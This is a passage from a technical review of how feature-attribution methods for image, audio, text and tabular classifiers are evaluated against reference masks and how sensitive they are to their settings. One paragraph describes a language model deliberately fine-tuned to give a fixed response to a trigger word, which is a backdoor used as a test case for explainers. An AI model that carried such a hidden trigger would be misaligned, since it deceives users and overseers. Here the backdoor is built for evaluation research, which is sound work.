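Measures don't always disagree this much. Arras and colleagues tuned ten explainers on mass accuracy and again on rank accuracy, the share of the $|G|$ highest-scoring features that fall inside the mask. They got the same settings with both measures, with a few exceptions such as the choice of layer for Grad-CAM. That is reassuring, but mass and rank accuracy are more alike than the pointing game and a test of the object's full extent.

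Even when several agreement measures improve together, an explanation may not become more faithful to the model. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour classifier to keep its Grad-CAM heatmaps consistent when a scan is flipped or cropped. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the pointing game score from 27 to 36 per cent and mass accuracy from 11 to 18 per cent. On two tests of faithfulness, however, the insertion score improved but the deletion score got worse.

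### False positives and false negatives

Importance outside the mask is a false positive, and a gap inside the mask is a false negative. Several researchers want to penalise false positives more, because a model may need only part of the marked region. If a classifier recognises a gazelle by its horns alone, an explanation that leaves the legs blank is correct. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore argue that a measure should largely ignore false negatives. Mass accuracy ignores them completely, so C gets a perfect score.

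AUC does penalise gaps, and Bolaños and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice. One of their models counts kick-drum hits in a recording. Their masks cover each hit in full, but nearly all of its energy comes at the start, so the quiet tail is probably irrelevant to the model. They dropped more and more of the tail from the scoring. With only the first quarter of a second left, the best explainer's average AUC came close to 1.0, and the ranking of the six explainers stayed the same. They conclude that a mask that covers too much can still rank explainers and guide the choice of settings, though they want evidence from other data. The six-feature example supports their caution, since dropping feature 3 from the scoring raises C's AUC from 0.75 to 1.0, level with A. The ranking stays the same only if the extra region lowers all the explainers' AUCs by about the same amount.

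Because mass accuracy ignores gaps, it can give a perfect score to an incomplete explanation. In the XAI-TRIS task where the label depends on two shapes together, an explanation that highlights only one of them would score 1.0. Attribution scores of 5 and 0 for the two microphones would also give a mass accuracy of 1.0, even with both in the mask.

Earth mover's distance penalizes gaps lightly when the mask is compact, but heavily when its parts are far apart. If the mask contains features 1 and 6 and an explanation puts all its importance on feature 1, half of that importance must move five steps, which gives a distance of 2.5. A uniform map, which carries no information, has a distance of only 1.0. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the distance doesn't fully account for a model that uses only a subset of the marked pixels, and they added mass accuracy partly for that reason.

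### Choices inside the measure

Many explainers give negative scores, which the formulas for mass accuracy and earth mover's distance can't handle directly. In the microphone example, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave 5 and −3. If the mask contains only the first microphone, taking absolute values gives a mass accuracy of 5/8, or 0.63. Discarding negative values gives 1.0, but it can hide a suppressor. Leaving the signs in gives 2.5, which is meaningless as a share. Gjølbye and colleagues take absolute values.

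Colour images also require a choice of how to combine scores, because gradient-based explainers return three per pixel, one for each channel. Gevaert and colleagues mention the average and the maximum absolute value. Arras and colleagues tried ten methods and reported the best for each explainer and measure. Adding up the squared scores generally worked best for mass accuracy, and taking the largest absolute value worked best for rank accuracy.

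Squaring the scores of the six features makes large scores larger relative to small ones, so A's mass accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.91 and B's from 0.8 to 0.89. A now has the higher mass accuracy, although neither the order of the features within each explanation nor the AUC has changed. Adding 1 to every score in A lowers its mass accuracy to 0.39, again with no effect on AUC. Comparing mass accuracies is therefore fair only if every map is normalised in the same way.

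Evaluators can also blur the maps. Zhang and colleagues did this slightly for three rival explainers, which improved those explainers' results a little. They also widened every mask by 15 pixels because one rival's maps were only seven cells across.

A benchmark must then combine the scores of many examples. Suppose an explainer hits 90 per cent of 900 photographs of people and 10 per cent of 100 photographs of kites. Its average is 82 per cent over photographs but 50 per cent over categories. Zhang and colleagues average over categories. The mean and the median can also differ. In tests by Arras and colleagues, integrated gradients had a mean mass accuracy of 0.71 and a median of 0.81, because it scored very low on a minority of images.

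Researchers also leave some examples out. Bolaños and colleagues score only recordings that the model classified correctly, because a model that makes a mistake may have relied on something outside the mask. This also excludes the errors that an engineer would most want explained. Arras and colleagues drop images for which Grad-CAM returned a blank map, which makes Grad-CAM look more dependable than it is.

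### Controls

To interpret a score, the reader needs to know what a map would get without any information about the model. For mass accuracy, a uniform map gets the mask's share of the input, which is 0.33 in the six-feature example. A mass accuracy of 18 per cent is nine times this baseline if a tumour fills 2 per cent of a scan, but only slightly above it if the tumour fills 15 per cent. AUC is easier to interpret in this respect, because a uniform or random map gets 0.5 on average whatever the size of the mask.

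A random map is a weak baseline because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. On one of Zhang and colleagues' two photograph collections, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5 per cent in the pointing game, while layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through the network layer by layer, scored 68.1 per cent with one of the classifiers. The centre's score dropped to 42.6 per cent on harder images, where the object filled less than a quarter of the frame and another kind of object was present. For measures that use the whole map, the equivalent baseline is a blob in the centre. In the six-feature example, a blob split between features 3 and 4 gets a mass accuracy of 0.5 and an AUC of 0.63, so it beats the uniform map without using the model or the input.

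Edge detectors are a tougher control because they respond to the image but not to the model. Clark and colleagues used the Sobel and Laplace filters, along with random noise and the image itself. On smoothed-noise backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly every explainer in two of their four tasks. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the filters' success to the sharp outlines of the shapes. Both filters failed in their examples of brain scans with soft-edged artificial lesions. An explainer that scores below an edge detector may still be faithful to the model, but its agreement score is not evidence that it is.

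Arras and colleagues added a control for explainers that highlight objects regardless of the question. Their model answers questions about scenes with several objects, such as what colour a particular sphere is. They scored each explanation against the object the question was about, then against all the objects together. Integrated gradients put 71 per cent of its importance on the right object and more than 90 per cent on all the objects together, so roughly a fifth went to the other objects.

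## Where reference masks come from and how well methods recover them

Every measure of agreement treats the reference mask as correct. Researchers get these masks by asking people to draw them, generating synthetic data with an informative feature in a known place, or building a model by hand and reading off which inputs it uses. Each approach relies on a different assumption, which determines whether a poor score counts against the explainer.

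### Masks that people draw

Annotators draw boxes around objects in photographs, radiologists outline lesions, and listeners mark when sounds start and stop. They usually do this without seeing the model, so anyone who reuses their work as a reference mask has to assume that the model relies on what people marked. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) states this assumption for the pointing game, IoU and a related box test, saying that an explanation of a label should highlight a region that overlaps the box an annotator drew for that label.

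Attribution methods are often tested on chest X-rays, with mixed results. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used eye-tracking data from five radiologists instead of drawn masks. On one measure, heatmaps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as one radiologist's gaze matched another's. But the study didn't analyse the maps separately for each disease, so a map could score well by highlighting the places radiologists look at on any X-ray.

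In other, earlier comparisons summarized in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), heatmaps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. Several explainers also failed tests of localization, robustness or repeatability, and some heatmaps barely changed when researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

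For their own test, they trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital: a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They tested both on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings at Stanford, they had a reference outline and the single point that radiologists considered most representative. The radiologists' point fell inside the outline 88.8 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for the peak of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM heatmap and 38.1 per cent for the peak of the transformer's.

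Hit rates varied widely with the type of finding. At the original hospital, the peak of the convolutional network's heatmap fell inside the box for 96.4 per cent of enlarged hearts. In Hanoi it did so for only 5.3 per cent of cases of pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs. An enlarged heart is big and sits near the middle of the film, so a heatmap could score a hit there even if it reflected little of how the model worked.

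The transformer's low score of 38.1 per cent may reflect a weakness in Grad-CAM more than any reliance by the transformer on the wrong parts of the image. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each explanation concentrated on the chest. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP results agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.62, but Grad-CAM's correlations with them were only 0.08 to 0.22. The researchers call Grad-CAM a weak explainer for this model.

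They also tested whether a plausible heatmap is a sign of a correct decision. For each finding that a model reported, they divided the share of importance falling on the chest by the chest's share of the image, so a uniform map gets 1. An informative ratio would be higher for correct reports than for false alarms. At the original hospital, a randomly chosen correct report had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen false alarm 48 per cent of the time for the convolutional network and 52 per cent for the transformer, which is about chance. The model's own confidence distinguished them better, at 65 and 66 per cent. In Hanoi the convolutional network's ratio was somewhat informative, at 62 per cent, but its confidence was still better, at 69. The chest is a much looser mask than the outline of a lesion, so these results don't show whether a tighter mask would help.

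In text, grammar can sometimes supply the mask. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) tested an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on sentences whose verb must agree with its subject. The mask is the subject noun alone, and an explanation counts as correct if it gives that word the highest score. In the simplest sentences, the model predicted the right verb form every time, but the subject ranked first in only 65 per cent of them. In sentences with two short verb phrases, such as "the senator smiles and laughs", the model was right at least 94 per cent of the time, but the subject ranked first in 25 per cent.

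In that second group, the mask might not match what the model relies on. A model that has to choose between "laughs" and "laugh" could copy the form of "smiles". An explanation that highlighted "smiles" would then be accurate, but the pointing game would count it as a miss.

### Time stamps for sounds

Dumpis and Virtanen (2026), in *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, ran a similar test on sound. Software mixed their recordings, so the time stamps are exact, but they mark when each sound starts and stops, as a human listener would. Each ten-second clip had one to three household sounds, such as a dog or a blender, over quiet background noise.

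They trained a classifier to identify the sounds in a clip, using labels that didn't include when the sounds occurred. They then ran integrated gradients with 50 steps and a silent baseline, averaged the absolute scores over each tenth of a second, and checked the highest-scoring stretches against the time stamps. For comparison, they trained two detectors that make a separate prediction for each moment, one using only lists of the sounds in each clip and the other using the time stamps.

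| Method | Mean IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 82.6% |
| Detector trained on lists of sounds | 0.42 | 97.3% |
| Detector trained on time stamps | 0.45 | 97.9% |
| Random scores | 0.19 | 28.3% |
| Loudness | 0.16 | 15.9% |

Integrated gradients clearly recovers some information about timing, since its IoU is twice that of random scores. Dumpis and Virtanen also say that it approaches the detectors, but that claim depends on the threshold. They used separate clips to choose a threshold for integrated gradients, the 56th percentile. They also report that the two detectors reach IoUs of 0.54 and 0.65 at their own best thresholds, well above the 0.42 and 0.45 in the comparison. Most of the gap seems to have disappeared because the comparison used a threshold that suited integrated gradients.

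A percentile threshold also limits the score for short sounds. The 56th percentile keeps the top 44 per cent of a 10-second clip, or 4.4 seconds, so a perfect explanation of a one-second clatter of dishes would get an IoU of at most 1/4.4, or 0.23. Integrated gradients got 0.20 for dishes, and even the detector trained on time stamps got only 0.24. For electric shavers, which make a steady sound, integrated gradients got 0.67.

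Dumpis and Virtanen offer another reason for the low scores on brief or changeable sounds. Their classifier keeps only the strongest evidence from the whole clip, so the explanation may mark a few distinctive moments rather than the whole sound. If so, the explanation is right and the mask covers too much, as with the tails of the kick drums in the previous section.

### When the score grades the model

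An accurate explanation can still disagree with the mask. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that a mismatch between an explanation and people's prior knowledge should count against the model. The paper compares two versions of a simple linear classifier with the same accuracy. One gets a perfect score in the pointing game. The other, which differs by a change people can't perceive, scores zero because the highest attribution always falls in the top left corner of the image.

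This is a sound objection to using agreement with the reference masks to score the explainer. Attributing every mismatch to the model would also be a mistake, because that assumes the explanation is accurate, which is what the test was meant to check. For Grad-CAM on the X-ray transformer, the mismatch probably came from the explainer.

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) show how much a score can depend on the model when the explainer stays the same. They took image networks pre-trained in several ways, froze all but the final classification layer, and trained that layer twice, once with the usual cross-entropy loss and once with binary cross-entropy. They then ran the same explainers on both versions.

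They made their masks without annotators by putting photographs of different classes together in a grid. They then measured how much of the positive importance for each class fell in the correct cell. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the score for a network pre-trained with DINO, which uses no labels, rose from 52 to 92 per cent when they switched to binary cross-entropy loss. For CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, it rose from 19 to 51 per cent.

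They trace this to a property of the softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount $\delta$ to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{y_c + \delta}}{\sum_k e^{y_k + \delta}} = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

Suppose a grid contains a cat and a dog, and the frozen network outputs 2 for a cat feature and 1 for a dog feature. One classification layer doubles each feature to get its class score, which gives 4 for cat and 2 for dog. Another layer does the same, then adds three times the dog feature to both scores, which gives 7 and 5. The difference is 2 in both cases, so both layers give a cat probability of 88 per cent. The first layer's cat score comes entirely from the cat's cell, but 3 of the second layer's 7 points come from the dog's cell, so the share in the correct cell falls from 100 to 57 per cent.

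Ordinary cross-entropy gives these two layers the same loss, because it depends only on the probabilities. Binary cross-entropy treats each class score separately, so it penalises a layer that raises the cat score whenever a dog appears. Gairola and colleagues built a pair of layers like this for a real network. The layers made identical predictions on every image, but their explanations scored 65.7 and 11.9 per cent.

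Neither explanation of the cat score in the example is wrong. They differ because the score includes an arbitrary shift. If the explainer were applied to the difference between the cat and dog scores, both layers would give 4 for the cat's cell and −2 for the dog's. So the choice of output to explain affects agreement, as the explainer's settings do.

Integrated gradients and LIME also improved with binary cross-entropy, but Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on ordinary networks. A ranking of explainers on one model may therefore not hold for another, even if the two models differ only in their last layer.

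### Features planted in synthetic data

A program that generates an image can record where it places each object, so nobody has to draw the mask. The program also controls which features predict the label. This approach still assumes that a model that learns the task will use only the planted feature.

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, a question-answering benchmark that uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Two questions about the same scene can have different masks. When the researchers tested ten explainers on the benchmark, some results contradicted earlier comparisons.

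A mask that covers only the object the question asks about may be too narrow. If a scene has a large sphere and a small one, a model may need to compare their sizes to say what colour the large one is. Some importance on the small sphere would then be correct. Some of the importance that integrated gradients gave to other objects may be correct for the same reason.

Another design pastes objects into photographs of places and trains one model to name the object and another to name the place. Gevaert and colleagues explain that the object's known position provides a relative ground truth. The object should matter more to the model that names objects than to the one that names places. They left this test out of their own comparison because it works only on that dataset.

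XAI-TRIS, from Clark and colleagues, is designed to include suppressors. In three of its four tasks, each image is a weighted sum of a shape $a$ and background noise $\eta$:

$$x = \alpha\, a + (1 - \alpha)\,\eta$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how clearly the shape stands out. The shapes are tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from Tetris. In the simplest task, images of one class have a T near the top left corner, and images of the other have an L near the bottom right. The mask covers both places in every image, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

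A model could solve this task by looking only at the top left corner, since only one of the two classes has a T there. An accurate explanation of that model would highlight only half of the mask. Its mass accuracy could still be 1.0, but its IoU could not exceed about 0.5. Clark and colleagues say that such an explanation must count as equally correct.

Background noise creates a different problem when it is similar in nearby pixels, because a good model will then use the background, just as the microphone system used the corner microphone. In one version of the benchmark, the noise in each pixel is independent, so background pixels don't help the model. In another, a filter blurs the noise, and the noise in two pixels eight positions apart has a correlation of about 0.85. Subtracting the right proportion of a background pixel at that distance would remove almost three-quarters of the noise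 variance from a pixel in the shape.

The mask still excludes the background because the background alone has no relation to the label. An explainer that accurately shows a model's use of the background therefore gets a lower score.

Clark and colleagues ran sixteen explainers, mostly with default settings, on three types of model, keeping only models with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Many explainers did no better than random maps or edge filters, and explanations could differ greatly between types of model. This is a serious failure for a scientist who wants to find features related to the outcome, but less clearly one for an engineer, because the background was useful for prediction and the models may have used it in different ways. Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal, their method for removing suppressors from explanations, on the same benchmark.

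*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that changes what the model learns but keeps the type of mask the same. The images show shapes or pictures of dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In one set, every shape appears equally often on every background. In the other, some shapes appear more often on particular backgrounds, so the background becomes a shortcut.

Integrated gradients assigned 95 per cent of the importance to the shape for a convolutional network trained on the balanced set, and 53 per cent for one trained on the unbalanced set. The lower score counts in the method's favour, because integrated gradients detected the shortcut the second network had learned. Treating the scores as grades for the method would wrongly suggest that it worked well on one dataset and poorly on the other.

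A vision transformer trained on the balanced set scored only 68 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers may use a wider area of the image because their design doesn't favour neighbouring pixels. Another possibility is that integrated gradients may work less well on transformers. We can't tell which explanation is right from the mask, because it only marks where the shape is, not which parts of the image the transformer uses.

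### Measuring the trained model's response

One way around this problem is to remove each planted part and see how the trained model responds. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, start from FunnyBirds, a 2023 collection of computer-generated birds made from separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The reference importance of part $j$ is the change in the model's output $f$ when that part disappears:

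$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $S_j$ is the set of pixels in the part and $x \setminus S_j$ is the image without it. The original collection includes birds with missing parts in its training data, so these altered images are not unfamiliar to the model. The reference also doesn't require an accurate model, because it describes whatever the model has learned.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the idea to three other kinds of data. For silhouettes, they remove the colour from the birds. For time series, they trace the outline of a silhouette and record each point's distance from the centre, which gives up to 1,251 values. Removing a wing then changes one stretch of the series. For tables, they use three numerical features with 100 equal steps from 0 to 1 and measure the change in output when one feature drops by a single step.

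Their main measure is similarity, which adds up the overlap between the explanation and the reference, and a perfect match scores 1. They tested nine explainers, but not all of them on every kind of data.

| Data | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.38 (integrated gradients and DeepLIFT) | 0.29 (LIME) |
| Time series | 0.52 (RISE) | 0.007 (KernelSHAP) |
| Tables | 0.98 (gradient) | 0.56 (LIME) |

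RISE hides random parts of the input and averages the results. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity on the input with its activity on a baseline input and passes the difference back to the features.

The gradient gets a near-perfect score largely because the reference measures almost the same quantity, the output's response to a change of one hundredth of a feature's range. Integrated gradients instead explains the change in output between zero and the actual input, so its lower similarity of 0.64 isn't evidence of an error.

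Settings probably also explain some of the low scores. KernelSHAP treated each of the 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. On silhouettes it used 25 samples, while the SHAP library's default is more than 2,000. The ranking of methods here also depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes but the highest score, 0.93, on a variant of AUC. The gradient scored 0.50 on that variant, the same as a random map.

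Removing one part at a time has the same weakness as occlusion with a small patch. If a model can recognise a bird from either its beak or its tail, removing only one wouldn't change the prediction, so the reference would give both parts zero importance.

### Models built by hand

If a researcher sets a model's weights by hand, the mask can describe the model directly. Lee and colleagues did this for the main part of XAI-Units. They built small networks, most with ten inputs, so that each has one known behaviour, and paired each with a synthetic dataset. Many of the tests compare a method's scores with a full set of correct scores, using mean squared error.

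In the easiest test, the network returns a weighted sum of its inputs. Almost every explainer had an error of zero, and the worst had an error of 0.005. The explainers had more trouble when one feature cancelled another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose temperature is normal only because of a fever-reducing drug.

A simple function shows why cancellation is hard for methods based on gradients:

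$$f(x, c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10c)$$

Here $c = 1$ switches off the effect of $x$. With $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, the output is 0 and stays 0 under a small change to either input, so both gradients are 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives 0 for both features, because the function is flat along the whole path. The Shapley values are 1 for $x$ and −1 for $c$, which shows that the two features have opposite effects.

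In the cancellation test, all three gradient-based explainers had an error of 0.175. Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders, had an error of 0.055, and KernelSHAP had 0.470.

Lee and colleagues attribute the weak results of KernelSHAP and LIME on such tests to their use of a linear model to approximate a non-linear one. That can be true of LIME, but it can't fully explain KernelSHAP's results, because with enough samples its coefficients are Shapley values for any function, linear or not. Shapley value sampling estimates the same quantity and did much better. If it used the same baseline as KernelSHAP, the gap between them is sampling error, which a user could reduce by changing an approximation setting.

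A different test uncovered an error in Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT. Lee and colleagues built a classifier in which some features add the same amount to every class score. This doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so these features should get no importance. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend explaining the class scores and then applying a correction for the shared part, but Captum applied the correction to the probabilities. Its default version had an error of 62.9, which fell to exactly zero when Lee and colleagues followed the recommended procedure.

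On networks trained in the ordinary way for the same task, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so tests on trained models alone would probably have missed the bug.

The text test uses a model more like the ones people use. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word, so the reference mask marks that word. They made two versions of the model, and one responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks.

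| Explainer | Share on trigger word, more reliable version | Share on trigger word, less reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Removing one word at a time suits this task well because a single word controls the response. It would do worse on a model that responded to either of two trigger words. Integrated gradients has to evaluate the model at points between a blank and a word, which correspond to no actual text, and Lee and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its poor result. The explainers ranked in the same order on both versions of the model, but their scores were not comparable across versions. A score of 0.08 was the best on one version and would have been close to the worst on the other.

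If we construct a model ourselves, we know which inputs it ignores, so an explainer that gives those inputs high scores is wrong under any definition of dependence. But knowing the model doesn't always determine how to divide credit among the inputs it uses. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values divide credit differently for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, even though the function is fully known. Lee and colleagues derived their reference scores by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. An explainer that uses a different baseline could score lower because it measures something different.

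The hand-built networks are also small, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on them may not carry over to real networks. They ran the same tests on trained networks, where errors were generally larger. For example, the error for integrated gradients rose from zero to 0.084 in a test where one feature changes another's weight. Some of that increase may come from the attribution method, and some from trained networks that had not learned exactly the intended rule.

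### What a score supports

| Source of the mask | What a high score supports | What a low score supports |
|---|---|---|
| People draw it | The highlights fall where people expect. This is evidence about the model only if the explainer also beats controls such as a central blob and an edge filter. | Something doesn't match: the model, the explainer, its settings or the mask. More tests are needed to find out which. |
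| A program plants a feature | The explainer finds features related to the outcome in this kind of data. | The explainer may be wrong, or the model may use suppressors, a shortcut or only part of the planted feature. |
| Researchers remove planted parts from a trained model's input | The explainer predicts what happens when one part disappears. | The explainer may be wrong, or it may answer a different question, for example because it uses another baseline or removes several parts together. |
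| Researchers build the model by hand | The explainer handles this behaviour correctly with these settings. It may still fail on a large trained model. | The explainer, its settings or its code fails on this behaviour, provided that the reference scores answer the same question. |

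## How much an explanation changes when its settings change

Approximation settings and question-defining settings can both change an explanation, but for different reasons. A function of two features can show both cases:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2), \qquad x_1 = x_2 = 1$$

The output is 1. Suppose occlusion hides a feature by setting it to 0. With a patch size of 1, it hides one feature at a time, and the output stays at 1 because the other feature is still there. With a patch size of 2, it hides both and the output falls to 0:

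$$f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 0, \qquad f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$$

So each feature scores 0 with the small patch and 1 with the large one. Both scores are correct, because losing one feature does harm only if the other is lost too. Patch size is therefore a setting that defines the question.

Shapley values answer a third question about the same function. Whichever feature arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature 0.5. With fifty features there are far too many orders to try, so software draws some at random. If it drew $n$ random orders here, the score of $x_1$ would be the fraction in which $x_1$ came first. The standard deviation of that score is

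$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a single order, the scores are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, depending on the random seed. The standard deviation of each score across seeds is 0.1 with 25 orders and 0.01 with 2,500. The number of orders is an approximation setting, so differences between runs are errors.

Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, varied both kinds of setting in one method. Their explainer shows which parts of an image move it closer to or further from a second item, such as a caption, in a model's internal representation. Like RISE, it hides random parts of the image many times. When they reran it with different seeds, the standard deviation of a pixel's score was 0.14 with 100 masks, 0.06 with 500 and 0.03 with 2,000, which closely follows the square-root rule.

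Meijer and Bos also varied how much of the image each mask leaves visible. For a photograph of a car and the caption "a bicycle", the heatmap highlighted the wheels when the masks kept 10 per cent or less of the image, and the car's body when they kept 20 to 90 per cent. They suggest that when little else is visible, the model may treat the wheels as parts of a bicycle. Using more masks would make each heatmap vary less between runs, but it wouldn't remove the difference between the two.

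### The SAM study

Bansal and colleagues describe *SAM* as the first systematic study of how sensitive explainers are to their settings. They examined seven explainers: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest area to blur that brings the class score close to zero.

They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, had ordinary training. The other two had the same designs but had adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist small pixel changes chosen to fool it. Such classifiers are called robust, but adversarial training lowers their accuracy. ResNet-50 labelled 76 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly with ordinary training and 56 per cent with adversarial training.

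For each photograph, Bansal and colleagues made a reference heatmap, usually with default settings, then changed one setting and compared the new heatmap with the reference. They measured similarity in three ways. Spearman correlation compares the rank order of the pixels, another measure compares the directions of edges, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Identical maps score 1 on all three. The table gives average SSIM.

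| Setting changed | Reference value | Other values | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, noisy copies | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion, patch width in pixels | 53 | 52, 54 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion, patch width in pixels | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME, random seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
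| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The LIME results are the clearest evidence of a defect, because similarity for the ordinary classifiers fell below 0.6 when only the seed changed. LIME looked much steadier when edges were compared, probably because two maps drawn with the same superpixels share many outlines even if their scores differ.

SmoothGrad's sensitivity to the number of copies also comes from estimation error. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies, and Bansal and colleagues agree that the heatmaps can look stable, but the pixel values were still changing. By the square-root rule, Captum's default of 5 copies leaves about three times as much random error as 50.

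Large changes in patch width can change a heatmap substantially. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black background and ran occlusion with five patch widths from 5 to 53 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the heatmaps for patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels were blank, because enough of the ball stayed visible for the classifier to recognise it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. The blank maps correctly show that no small piece of the large ball was necessary, and would mislead only someone who took them to mean that the ball didn't matter.

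SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation gave much steadier explanations for the robust classifiers than for the ordinary ones. This makes sense for SmoothGrad, because if noise barely changes the gradient, averaging over a few noisy copies of the input is enough. The number of samples an explainer needs therefore depends on the model as well as the method. But with large changes in patch width, the robust ResNet-50 had less stable explanations than the ordinary one, and for LIME the three similarity measures gave conflicting results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training protects a classifier against small pixel changes but not against the loss of a whole patch.

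More search steps don't guarantee a better map in Meaningful Perturbation, so the number of steps is hard to place in either kind of setting. It looks like an approximation setting, which should bring the map closer to a final answer as it increases. Bansal and colleagues compared the default of 300 steps with 10, 150 and 450. On a photograph of a couch, the ordinary ResNet-50's map looked stable after 379 and 409 steps but noisy again after 449, whereas the robust version's map settled within about ten.

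The blur radius defines what "absent" means, so changing it changes the question. Raising it from 5 to 10 to 30 made the highlights more scattered for the ordinary ResNet-50 but smoother for the robust one. Someone comparing the two classifiers could reach opposite conclusions about which had the tidier explanations, depending on the radius.

A steadier heatmap can also hide a real difference between models. As Bansal and colleagues added noisy copies, SmoothGrad's maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 looked more like the robust version's plain gradient maps, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to about 1.4. The two classifiers behave quite differently, but a user who saw only the smoothed maps might think they were more alike than they are.

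### What averages hide

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether the changes affected the explanations' scores on three tests: deletion, insertion (which restores the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image) and localization error (which measures how badly a heatmap locates the main object). For LIME on the ordinary ResNet-50, the average localization error was 0.30. The standard deviation between seeds for a single photograph was typically 0.16, about half the average error.

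Averaging over the whole collection hid most of this variation. Suppose one seed gives errors of 0.1 and 0.5 on two photographs and another seed gives 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.3 both times, although the explanation of each photograph has changed a lot. A researcher comparing explainers over thousands of images can safely ignore this, but a doctor looking at one X-ray can't.

Changing a setting that alters the question an explanation answers can shift the average score much more than changing the random seed, because it may raise or lower the scores of many images together. For LIME, the standard deviation of the average insertion score was about 130 times as large when the number of superpixels changed as when the seed changed.

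Even tiny changes to a setting can matter for a single image. Changing the patch width from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 barely altered the heatmaps, but the localization error for the two ordinary classifiers varied by 0.09 and 0.12, about a quarter of their average errors of 0.35 and 0.46. (The text of *SAM* says about 10 per cent, but the numbers in its table give a quarter.) The error probably varies this much because locating an object involves a threshold, so a small change in a few scores can move the boundary a long way.

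### Image regions

Later work has looked closely at how LIME divides an image. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, trained classifiers to spot damage and fungal infection in barley grains. They show two LIME heatmaps of the same grain and model that differ only in the segmentation, and the highlighted areas are visibly different. This illustrates the effect of segmentation but does not measure it. They also report that settings published for standard photographs did not work on their grains.

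Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured the effect on scanned documents. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort pages into types such as invoices, budgets and forms, then ran LIME with nine segmentations. Two came from standard superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC, and the others used boxes around the printed text, a grid, or both. They also varied the number of masked copies from 100 to 8,000.

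To measure random error, Telnoff and colleagues repeated each explanation with new masked copies and correlated the rankings of the regions. The average correlation was 0.43 for quickshift, the LIME package's default, 0.79 for SLIC, 0.93 for text boxes and 0.98 for a plain grid of 16 rectangles. They attribute the higher correlations to regions that align with the structure of the page. The number of regions may matter more, because the plain grid ignores the text and still had the highest correlation, while combining text boxes with a fine grid lowered the correlation to 0.62. More regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same number of copies. Segmentation therefore affects how many copies an explanation needs, as well as which question it answers.

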